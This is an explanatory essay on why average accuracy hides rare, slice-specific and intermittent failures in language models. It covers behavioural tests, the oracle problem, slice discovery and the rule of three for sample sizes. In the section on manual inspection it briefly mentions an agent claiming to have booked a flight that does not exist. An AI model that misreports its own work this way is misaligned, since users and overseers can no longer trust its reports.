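# Why average accuracy misses rare failures in language models, and when automated behavioural tests can replace reading outputs by hand

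## What does an accuracy score measure, and what else can be checked?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. People use language models as chatbots, writing and coding assistants, and agents, which also take actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Developers need to know how well a model works before they release it. They usually summarize its performance in one number, aggregate accuracy, which is the share of all test items that the model gets right.

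A model with high overall accuracy can still fail badly on rare inputs, on some groups of inputs, or once in many attempts at the same input. These long-tail failures are rare in overall use. Engineers can look for them by writing automated tests that each check one requirement, or by reading the model's outputs. Reading outputs takes skilled people a lot of time, so many teams would like tests to replace it.

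### Held-out evaluation

Developers measure accuracy by running a trained model on examples with known answers and counting how many it gets right. They keep these examples out of the training data because the model could otherwise score well by recalling memorised answers. A high score on held-out examples suggests that the model will also do well on further examples of the same sort. A standard collection of test examples that many developers share is called a benchmark.

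NIST's *New Report* on the statistics of AI evaluation, published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that an accuracy score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is too little evidence to say that they differ on the wider population.

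Someone deciding whether to release a customer-support assistant needs to know how accurate it will be on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that real users send after release. A held-out score estimates that accuracy only if the test items resemble that mix. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the test items are fresh, independent random draws from the distribution of interest and the training process had no access to them. The method is then mathematically sound, and evaluators can calculate how far off the estimate is likely to be.

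The second condition is hard to guarantee because large models train on much of the internet, which may include the test questions or the web pages behind them. Talwar points out that this is not always a problem. If a transit agency offers a chatbot, riders will ask it "How much is a monthly pass?", and its answer matters even if the question appears many times in its training data. Removing the question to avoid this overlap would make the test less like real use.

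It is often hard to make a test set resemble real use. Test items usually come from the same source as the training data, and Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues warned in *Beyond Accuracy* (2021) that they then share its biases, so the score can overstate real-world performance. Real use also changes over time. *Robustness Gym* (2021) gives the example of a model that identifies names in news articles and becomes outdated as new names appear, while its score on the old test set stays the same.

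Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, measured such an effect. They took systems built for a well-known set of questions about Wikipedia passages and wrote new test sets for them. On new Wikipedia questions, they found no sign that years of reusing the old test set had led developers to overfit to it. But average scores on F1, a 100-point measure of overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. People who answered the same questions showed little or no drop. Current models are far stronger than those systems, so the figures do not carry over, but the experiment shows that a sound test set can still be a poor guide to performance on a different kind of input.

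Users can type anything into a chat assistant, so it may be unclear what the test items should resemble. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that an evaluator can always define a distribution over possible inputs, but future conversations need not follow it. The evaluator has to argue that the test items represent a particular population of conversations, and that this population suits the intended use.

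### Three kinds of long-tail failure

Even if the test set matches real use, the score is still an average in which three kinds of failure can go unnoticed.

In many settings, a few inputs are very common and a vast number are very rare. For a support assistant, a rare input might be a request to refund a ticket whose holder has died. Talwar cites an analysis of 4.2 billion words of Reddit text, which contained 3.46 million distinct words. The 1,000 most common made up nearly three quarters of the text, and the 100,000 most common made up nearly 99%. Talwar concludes that an evaluator could assess an English text-to-speech system with a moderate number of words. This is true for overall accuracy but not for rare failures, because a system that mispronounced all the other 3.36 million words would lose only a little over one percentage point of accuracy.

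A slice is a subset of inputs that share a feature, such as a dialect, topic or grammatical form. A slice is weak if the model does markedly worse on it than on the rest of the inputs. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found that the chemistry questions were harder for the models than the physics or biology questions. A chemist who relied on the overall score would overestimate how well the models answer chemistry questions. The inputs in a weak slice can all be ordinary. For example, a customer who writes in a regional dialect may ask routine questions and get poor answers to most of them.

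A language model that usually answers an ordinary question well can occasionally answer it badly. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and in normal use the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To detect occasional failures, evaluators have to run the same item more than once, because a single success doesn't show whether the model always succeeds or was lucky. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) repeated each task and sorted the tasks into those that an agent solved every time, sometimes or never.

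Two groups of tasks can have the same average accuracy but differ in this third kind of failure. NIST compared word problems about small tables with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Models averaged about 83% on both. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, and more of the variation was between questions. The reverse was true for the logic questions.

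Results can still vary between runs when the deliberate randomness is turned off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task, using the setting that removes random picking where the model allowed it. Results still varied, which the paper attributes to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changing load on the servers. Consistency was low across all the models. The paper also notes that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often, or a harmless formatting error from a deleted file.

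These failures require different tests. An evaluator finds a failure on a rare input only by trying that input, and a weak slice only by grouping results by the relevant feature. Occasional failures show up when the evaluator runs the same input several times. A total score from one run over a random sample of inputs detects all three kinds of failure poorly.

### Behavioural tests and manual inspection

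A behavioural test checks whether an output meets one stated requirement, called a property. The tester looks only at what goes into the system and what comes out, which software engineers call black-box testing. This approach suits language models because a tester can apply it to another company's model without access to the training data or the model's structure, as Ribeiro and colleagues noted when they adapted it under the name CheckList.

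Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from January 2026, gives the example of a support agent that must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. One check is that the agent refunds no more than 100. A program sends the customer's request, records the agent's refund and compares the amount with the limit. Other tests can check that the agent verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund and that it sent a confirmation. A test suite is a collection of such tests that the team runs together on each new version.

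In manual inspection, people read a system's outputs and judge them, with or without a fixed checklist. For an agent, they read the transcript, which is the full record of a conversation or run, including the agent's tool calls (its requests to other software, such as a payment system). Suppose a support manager reads fifty refund transcripts and notices that the assistant keeps promising the money "today", although the bank takes five days. All fifty refunds passed the test because they were under the limit, and nobody had thought to write a test for promised dates.

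Reading outputs by hand can also miss failures. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Someone who reads only the conversation could easily accept a false claim that a program would catch by checking the database.

### The oracle problem

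The refund test is easy to automate because a simple comparison shows whether the output is acceptable. Checking whether the assistant explained the refund clearly is harder. In software testing, an oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct, which can be a stored answer, a rule, a program or a person. The difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle is called the oracle problem.

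*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, a tester can confirm that this is correct only by knowing the answer from another source. Without the full answer, testers can still run partial checks, such as whether any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4, or whether two runs on the same year agree. These checks catch some errors, but a function that wrongly reported 1900 as a leap year both times would pass them.

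Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the literature from 1978 to 2012 in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They found that researchers had made far more progress in generating test inputs automatically than in judging the outputs. They concluded that when no automated oracle (a way of deciding whether an output is correct) is adequate, the last resort is a person, who can draw on informal expectations and knowledge of the field.

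Language models make the problem worse because many different replies to a customer can be right. They also produce outputs that no simple rule can classify. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) contrasts two ways of creating faulty answers for research. If a program makes the fault, for instance by changing a number in a correct answer, a program can also verify that the fault is there. If a language model writes the faulty answer and the result looks odd, someone has to read it to tell whether the model finished the task, which is the work an oracle is supposed to save.

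An automated oracle is called a grader. Some graders are ordinary programs that compare an output with a stored answer or apply a rule. Many are language models that follow written instructions such as "check that the agent showed empathy". Anthropic advises teams to calibrate these against human judgement. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of language models as oracles for ordinary software and found that just over half of the systems reached a verdict without any specification of correct behaviour. Such a verdict is harder to defend if someone disputes it.

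Older kinds of oracle can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 airline tasks, including wrong stored answers and ambiguous instructions. When they kept only the other 26 tasks, the agents' measured accuracy rose significantly. Anthropic reports that a test recorded a failure when its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected solution would have.

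Graders and human readers sometimes miss failures and sometimes flag acceptable outputs. Sensitivity is the share of failures they flag, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs they leave unflagged. If ten messages state a wrong refund amount and the grader flags eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. A grader that flagged every message would catch all ten, but its specificity would be zero, and a person would still have to read every message.

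Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain a given failure. If ten messages in a thousand state a wrong amount, the prevalence is 1%. Prevalence depends on which messages you count. For example, wrong refund amounts will be more common among conversations about refunds than among all conversations.

### What a passed test shows

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". This principle is now standard teaching. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), published by ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, lists it first among seven principles of testing. The second is that testing everything is impossible, except in trivial cases.

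Suppose the assistant passes the refund test on 200 different requests. The team then knows that on those requests, in those runs, the assistant issued no refund above the limit. A differently worded request, or a second run of the same one, might still produce such a refund. The result also doesn't cover properties the test did not check, such as whether the money went to the right person. When commercial programs for detecting the mood of a text passed their simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the programs were not unfair enough to fail tests that simple.

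A passing result can also lose value over time. ISTQB warns that a team that repeats the same tests finds fewer and fewer new defects, although repetition still helps catch old defects that return. Even a product that meets every written requirement may not give its users what they need.

Dijkstra's remedy was for programmers to develop each program together with a proof that it is correct. A proof requires an exact statement of what the program must do, and nobody has one for a good reply to an upset customer. ISTQB's newer syllabus on testing AI systems instead calls for statistical approaches, because these systems behave probabilistically. With enough suitable trials, a tester can say that a failure is probably rarer than some stated rate, but not that it never happens. Likewise, a manager who reads fifty transcripts and finds nothing wrong learns about the rest only to the extent that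 those fifty are a fair sample.

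## How can a high average hide serious failures?

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Suppose a team sorts all its test items into slices that do not overlap. Overall accuracy is then the accuracy on each slice, multiplied by that slice's share of the items and added up:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here w₁ is the first slice's share of the items and a₁ is the model's accuracy on that slice. The shares add up to 1.

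Two customer-support assistants could both score 95% but serve some users very differently. The first is right 95% of the time on every kind of request. The second is right on 98.1% of requests in standard English, which make up 96% of the total, but on only 20% of requests in a regional dialect, which make up the other 4%. Its score is 0.96 × 0.981 + 0.04 × 0.20, or about 95%. Each assistant makes about 500 errors in 10,000 requests, but about 320 of the second one's errors fall on the 400 dialect requests. Dialect speakers therefore get wrong answers 5% of the time from the first assistant and 80% of the time from the second.

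The formula also gives the lowest accuracy a slice could have, which is 1 − (1 − A)/w, or zero if that number is negative. This happens when as many errors as possible fall in that slice. If average accuracy is 95%, a slice with half the items must be at least 90% accurate. A slice with a tenth of the items could be only 50% accurate, and one with a twentieth or less could fail completely.

Small slices also have little effect on the overall score when a team compares versions. In the example, standard requests are 24 times as common as dialect requests. An update could lower dialect accuracy from 20% to 8% and still leave the overall score at 95% if it raised standard accuracy by 0.5 points.

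Training also favours common cases, because a language model learns by reducing its average prediction error over the training text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact's expected effect on training is therefore proportional to how often it appears. Rare facts produce weak and irregular corrections, which later training on common material can overwrite.

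### Gaps shared by training and test data

The weights in the formula come from the test set, and real users may send a different mix of requests. If a regional office gets 20% of its requests in dialect, the second assistant's accuracy there is about 82%, while the first stays at 95%. If the test set has no dialect requests at all, the second assistant scores 98.1% and looks better than the first. This can easily happen when training and test items come from the same source, since dialect may then be missing from both.

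*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks for African languages translate generic questions into local languages, which tests whether a model can work in Yorùbá but not whether it gets facts about Nigeria right. The team had native speakers write 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate, and then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) got 66–79% right for the UK and US, but only 28–29% for Nigeria.

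A reader of general benchmark results would not expect this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists a score of 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 on a general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yorùbá and Igbo. Recalling exact statistics is harder than answering general-knowledge questions, so the UK and US scores are a fairer comparison, but the gap is very large even against those.

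### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A model can also score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without being the reason for it. A program that judges the mood of a review by its positive words will be right about most reviews but wrong about "not a good flight". Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial programs and found that they misread many negated sentences.

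The best-known study of how such failures stay hidden is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). It uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain subgroups nobody has labelled.

One of their cases was a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The work used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and found that 80% did.

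The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, the ones whose lives are in danger, than patients whom doctors had already treated.

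A model can also perform worse on some subgroups without relying on a shortcut. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 fractures across the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see. The 90.0% figure depends on only about four missed fractures.

This evidence comes from image classifiers that are now several years old, so the percentages do not apply to today's language models, but the ways of looking for hidden subgroups are still in use. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test items, but they will miss any subgroup they did not think of. They can instead look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, which takes less labelling but depends on someone noticing the pattern. Software can also sort the items into clusters and compare their error rates. In the chest X-rays, simple clustering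 produced one group in which 84% of cases had drains and another, with more errors, in which 17% did. On a different set of X-rays, clustering found no useful separation.

A language model's ability to recall a fact also depends on the order in which its training text stated that fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared questions that follow the order of the source text with questions that reverse it. For example, a model may be able to say which club hosted a band's first concert, but not which band first played at that club. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine, so a multiple-choice benchmark would not reveal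 this weakness.

### Errors of unequal harm

Accuracy counts all errors equally, however much damage they do. A team that cares about damage can multiply the number of errors of each kind by the cost of one such error, then add up the results. Suppose one version of a support assistant makes 500 errors in 10,000 conversations, and each costs about $1 of staff time. A new version makes 450 errors in the same number of conversations, but in ten of them it sends a $2,000 refund to the wrong person. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 95.5%, but the total cost of errors has risen from about $500 to more than $20,000.

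Rare errors are often the more harmful ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that serious diseases are usually less common than mild ones, so poor performance on a small subgroup may do the most harm to patients. Someone still has to judge how serious each kind of error is, and people may disagree. But counting all errors equally also involves a judgement, usually a poor one, that they are equally serious.

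Averaging over the parts of a task can also hide how rarely a model gets every part right. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,235 legal tasks in which the model reads a set of documents and drafts a piece of work. A grader checked each result against a list of criteria, with a median of 56 criteria per task. The model met 90.81% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 19.09% of the tasks.

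If the model missed each criterion independently and at the same rate, it would complete a task with 56 criteria less than 1% of the time. It completed 19% of the tasks, so there must be many misses in some tasks and none in others. A law firm would still need to know which criteria the model missed, because a task fails under this rule whether the draft omits a minor detail or a filing deadline.

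### Current models by dialect, language and rarity of fact

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) retested models on questions they had answered correctly in standard American English, rewritten with the grammar rules of other varieties of English. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini still answered 97.4% of these questions correctly in Chicano English and 92.6% in African American English. For Gemma 2B, a much smaller model, the figures were 94.0% and 85.1%. On a set of easier science questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most.

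These are small models by today's standards, and the measurement is rough. The researchers started with questions the models had answered correctly, so the scores could only fall, and some answers might have changed if the same question were simply repeated. The figures also include questions that the grammar rules left unchanged, which makes the effect look smaller. Still, a loss of 7.4 points matters to the people affected. If they sent 4% of all questions, that loss would lower the overall score by at most 0.3 points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

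A slice that combines two features can also be worse than either feature alone would suggest. Afolabi and colleagues asked questions in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was about 50% for UK and US facts in English, 27% for the same facts in Yorùbá, 20% for Nigerian facts in English, and 11.2% for Nigerian facts in Yorùbá. A report with one figure per language and one per country would leave out this worst combination.

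Each combination has only 100 questions, so a model's score on one is uncertain by about nine points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report, and a model that has memorised it can answer many of those questions. A 30-point gap between countries is still too big to be chance, but a difference of two or three points between models could easily be.

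A slice can also be too broad. The team tested their best model in English on questions about all 54 African countries. It got 98% right on politics and 96% on culture, but 26% on statistics. Someone who measured only overall accuracy on questions about Africa would get a middling figure and miss the weakness in statistics.

Developers often report accuracy across languages as a single average. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages mentioned above. The average would be the same if the model scored 95.5% in 41 languages and 32.5% in the last one. There is no reason to think it did, but readers can't rule it out from the average alone. In its February 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic included for the first time an assessment of the gap in accuracy between English and several languages with little digital text. This is more useful to speakers of those languages than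 a single average.

Even within English, models are less accurate on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues built a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared the fifth from the most visited pages with the fifth from the least visited. They first checked whether a model could complete a fact when given the passage it came from, which they took as evidence that the model had stored it. By this test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. They then asked four questions about each stored fact, eight times each, and counted the fact as known if the model answered each of the four correctly most of the time. By this standard, the model knew 84.6% of the popular facts and 63.3% of the rare ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from about 21 points to 12.5.

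All the facts came from Wikipedia, so even the rare ones are fairly prominent. Models may do worse on facts about a small town or a local by-law. The experiment also shows that wrong answers can have different causes. If the model never stored a fact, developers may need more training data. If it stored the fact but failed to recall it, more reasoning may be enough. Afolabi and colleagues concluded that the Nigerian statistics were mostly missing from the models, because letting the models answer in English barely helped. But answering in English removes only the difficulty of writing in another language, so a model could still have stored the figures and failed to recall them.

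### Worst-group accuracy

An evaluator who has divided the test items into groups can report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group. In the opening example, it is 95% for the first assistant and 20% for the second. Some developers also train models to improve it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard method. It reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst, rather than the average error.

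The measure requires someone to define the groups, and in practice evaluators use the information they already have, such as a user's country or a patient's age. *Beyond Metadata* warns that important failures in medical imaging do not always match the information developers have. Nobody had recorded which patients had a chest drain, so a worst-group figure by age or sex would not have isolated that failure.

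Worst-group accuracy is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 95% in each of 100 groups of 50 items, the probability that at least one group scores 86% or lower by luck is about 70%. An evaluator would therefore probably report a weak group that does not exist. Testing that group again on new items would expose the mistake.

### Automatic slice discovery

When the groups aren't known in advance, software can search for them. Early methods searched recorded attributes (*BehaviorBox*, 2025), so they could find only groups that those attributes described. Newer methods work from the inputs themselves.

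*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) finds and describes groups of images on which a model makes similar errors. It first turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It then groups images that are alike in both content and the kind of error the model made. Finally, it compares each group with thousands of phrases and picks the best fit, such as "skies without birds".

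To measure how well this works, the researchers created 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, one kind of image was rare in the training data. In others, the training data contained a misleading correlation or many wrong labels for one kind of image. Domino found 36% of the weak slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. Because Domino still missed nearly two thirds, a search that finds no weak slices is only limited evidence that none exist.

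The choice of embedding matters a great deal. Many earlier methods used the internal numbers of the model under test as the embedding. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training makes a network ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, so these numbers may leave out the detail that would identify the weak group. Domino's results on photographs fit this explanation. With trained models, embeddings from separate, general-purpose models were nearly 15 points more precise than those from the model under test. The difference was much smaller when the model under test relied on a misleading correlation, since it then had to represent the misleading feature.

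Planted slices show how many weak groups a method misses. Users also need to know how many of the groups it reports are real. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. For each set of 20 images, students described the kind of image they thought the model had trouble with, such as "broccoli on pizza". Some sets came from Domino, some from a method called PlaneSpot, and some were randomly chosen errors. The researchers gathered images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

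Of the descriptions the researchers could check, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. A description that fitted most of the images was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. The three students who saw each set all gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets.

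Because these methods look for errors, they can produce a convincing group of failures even where the model has no particular weakness. Suppose a method shows a support manager twenty failed conversations about wedding bookings. They clearly belong together, but there may be another thousand wedding conversations that went well and that the method did not pick. The manager can find out only by collecting a fresh sample of wedding conversations and measuring accuracy on all of them.

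Most of this evidence comes from images. For text, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studied toxic comment detection, where a model may do badly on comments about a particular group of people. Software proposed errors that might belong to the same slice, or set of related errors, and a person confirmed or rejected them. The software did well on several slices with only 2–10% of the available labels. Free-form writing is harder because there may be no clear line between right and wrong outputs. *BehaviorBox* therefore looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

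Users also have to decide how many groups to look for. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that this number strongly affects the quality of the results and that people often choose it by rule of thumb. Not every group corresponds to a separate fault. *HiBug2* (2025) found that fixing one weak group also improved others that overlapped with it.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail

Most slice discovery methods group inputs by content, but *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups them mainly by which models fail on them. If the same models fail on a maths problem and a science question, the two may require a similar skill even though their wording has nothing in common.

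Saban collected 18 models' results on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. He kept the 1,253 tasks on which at least one of four leading models failed. He described each task by which of the 18 models passed and failed it, plus a small amount of information about its wording. Clustering software used these descriptions to sort the tasks into 25 groups, and a language model named each group after reading five examples. Most groups contained tasks from more than one benchmark.

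He then asked how many tasks are needed to find a new model's weak areas. For each of the 18 models, he built the groups from the other 17 and tested that model on a small sample of tasks. He used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare the sample's ranking of the model's weak groups with the ranking from all the tasks. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, tau was 0.81, so about nine pairs in ten were in the right order. With 50 random tasks it was 0.34, or about two pairs in three.

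Random sampling is a weak baseline, however. A sample spread evenly over the six benchmarks, without any clustering, reached 0.64. At 100 tasks it was slightly ahead of Saban's method, and at 500 tasks several other methods did better. The advantage of Saban's method is therefore limited to small samples, which can easily miss a group.

Some of the underlying results also look doubtful. All four leading models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions and 453 of 500 short programming tasks. Such models normally do far better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scores 89.0% on the multilingual version of MMLU. A scoring fault seems more likely than a real weakness, so some of the 25 groups may consist of tasks that the software marked wrongly. More than half of the pass and fail entries for the 12 models taken from a public leaderboard were also missing, and Saban filled them in with averages.

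The method can help a team that wants a quick profile of a new model. But the groups contain only existing benchmark tasks, so the method cannot find a weakness on requests that no benchmark includes. Saban also does not claim that groups built from weaker models would suit much stronger ones.

### The case for averages

Average accuracy is easy to measure because a team needs only a set of items with known answers and does not have to label each item's dialect, topic or difficulty. It also varies less from sample to sample than accuracy on a small slice of the data. If a model is 95% accurate, its score on a random sample of 10,000 items will be within about 0.4 points of the true value 95% of the time. For a slice of 100 items, the margin is about four points.

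They are also useful for ranking models. Saban notes that other researchers have cut benchmarks to between a tenth and a hundredth of their size without changing the order of the models much. The order often holds within slices too. Afolabi and colleagues found that American models did better on Nigerian statistics than European and Chinese models did, and the order was the same for UK and US statistics. A Nigerian health ministry that chose a model by its general score would probably have picked one of the better ones, but badly misjudged how far to trust its answers.

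The number of possible slices also grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose an evaluator records ten yes-or-no features of each request, such as whether it is in dialect or mentions a refund. A slice can require each feature to be present or absent, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ or about 59,000 possible slices. Even if every slice must specify all ten features, there are 1,024 slices, and a test set of 10,000 items has fewer than ten for each on average. *CASPER* (2026) describes the same problem in automatic searches, which have to discard most of the slices they generate. With so many comparisons, some slices will look very bad by chance, and a team could waste months trying to fix them.

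These are good reasons to keep the average and to limit the number of slices. A team can choose perhaps twenty slices in advance, picking those where errors would do the most harm or where it expects the model to be weak. With 400 items in each, the margin for a slice at 95% accuracy is about two percentage points, and the whole test needs 8,000 items. If the slices do not overlap and together cover all requests, the team can also calculate an overall score from the same items by multiplying each slice's accuracy by its share of real requests and adding the results, as in the formula at the start. This weighting lets a rare slice have plenty of test items without distorting the average.

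Failures can still go unnoticed in slices that nobody thought to choose. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool for discovering such slices can give its users a false sense of security, and they advise also running standard evaluations on representative, accurately labelled test sets.

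## How many outputs must be checked to catch a rare failure?

A manager who reads fifty support transcripts and finds nothing wrong can do a short calculation to see how much this reveals about the thousands left unread.

### The rule of three

Suppose each output fails with probability p, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Each output is then acceptable with probability 1 − p, and the chance that n outputs are all acceptable is

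(1 − p)ⁿ

If one transcript in a hundred contains a false promise, a manager who reads fifty random transcripts has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing the problem. The table gives the chance of seeing no failure at other rates and sample sizes.

| True failure rate | 50 outputs | 300 outputs | 3,000 outputs | 30,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
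| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

The chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when the number of outputs, n, is about three times 1/p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a team checks n outputs and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. That limit is 6% for the manager's fifty transcripts, 4% for 75 and 2.5% for 120. To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 outputs without a failure.

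Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no complications. They advised using it for more than 30 cases. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With no complications in ten cases, the exact limit is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

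"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were at or above the limit, a sample with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. To lower the 5% to 1%, a team needs to check about 4.6/p outputs.

A system that meets the requirement can also fail such a test. Suppose the team needs to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit. A sample of 3,000 outputs will contain at least one failure 63% of the time. For the system to pass 95% of the time, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

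The team can design the test to allow some failures if it checks more outputs. It needs about 4.7/p outputs to allow one failure and about 6.3/p to allow two. It should choose the number of allowed failures and the sample size in advance, because extending the sample until the result looks good gives it extra chances to pass.

These figures assume that the outputs are drawn independently and at random from real use. Thirty messages from each of 100 conversations give 3,000 messages, but if the assistant misunderstands a customer at the start, all thirty messages in that conversation may be wrong. Such a sample may be little more informative than 100 independent messages. Requests that testers invented are not drawn from real use, so finding no failures on them puts no upper limit on the failure rate after release. If an update to the model changes the failure rate, outputs checked before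 the update no longer count towards the sample.

### Checkers that miss failures

The rule also assumes that the checker notices every failure. If a grader or reader has sensitivity s, the chance that an output fails and the checker flags it is p × s. The chance of seeing no flagged failure in n outputs is then (1 − ps)ⁿ, and the number of outputs needed rises from 3/p to about

3/(ps)

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a team needs 3,750 outputs if the checker catches 80% of failures, and 6,000 if it catches half. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

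A team that overestimates sensitivity will set its limit on the failure rate too low. If it assumes 80% and the true figure is 40%, its 3,750 clean outputs support a limit of only 1 in 500. Sensitivity also varies with the kind of failure. A grader may catch most wrong refund amounts but miss every false promise about when the money will arrive, because its instructions don't mention them. For those promises s is zero, so no number of clean outputs can support a limit on how often they occur.

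False alarms also add work. A grader with a specificity of 99% will flag about 30 of 3,000 acceptable outputs. The sample counts as clean only after someone has read all 30 and confirmed that none is a real failure.

### Small rates and large volumes

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of outputs. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations and handles 10,000 a day will fail about ten times a day. Even after 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so the next million conversations could contain about 1,000 failures.

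Google ran into this problem in May 2024, when it released AI Overviews, language-model summaries shown above the search results, to all its US users. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a post from later that month, the company had tested the feature extensively by trying to provoke bad answers, evaluating samples of typical queries and running it on a share of real search traffic.

Users soon found and shared strange answers anyway, along with many faked screenshots. One real answer relied on a satirical article about how many rocks a person should eat. Others repeated jokes from discussion forums, such as a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google said practically no one had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries would almost certainly have missed it.

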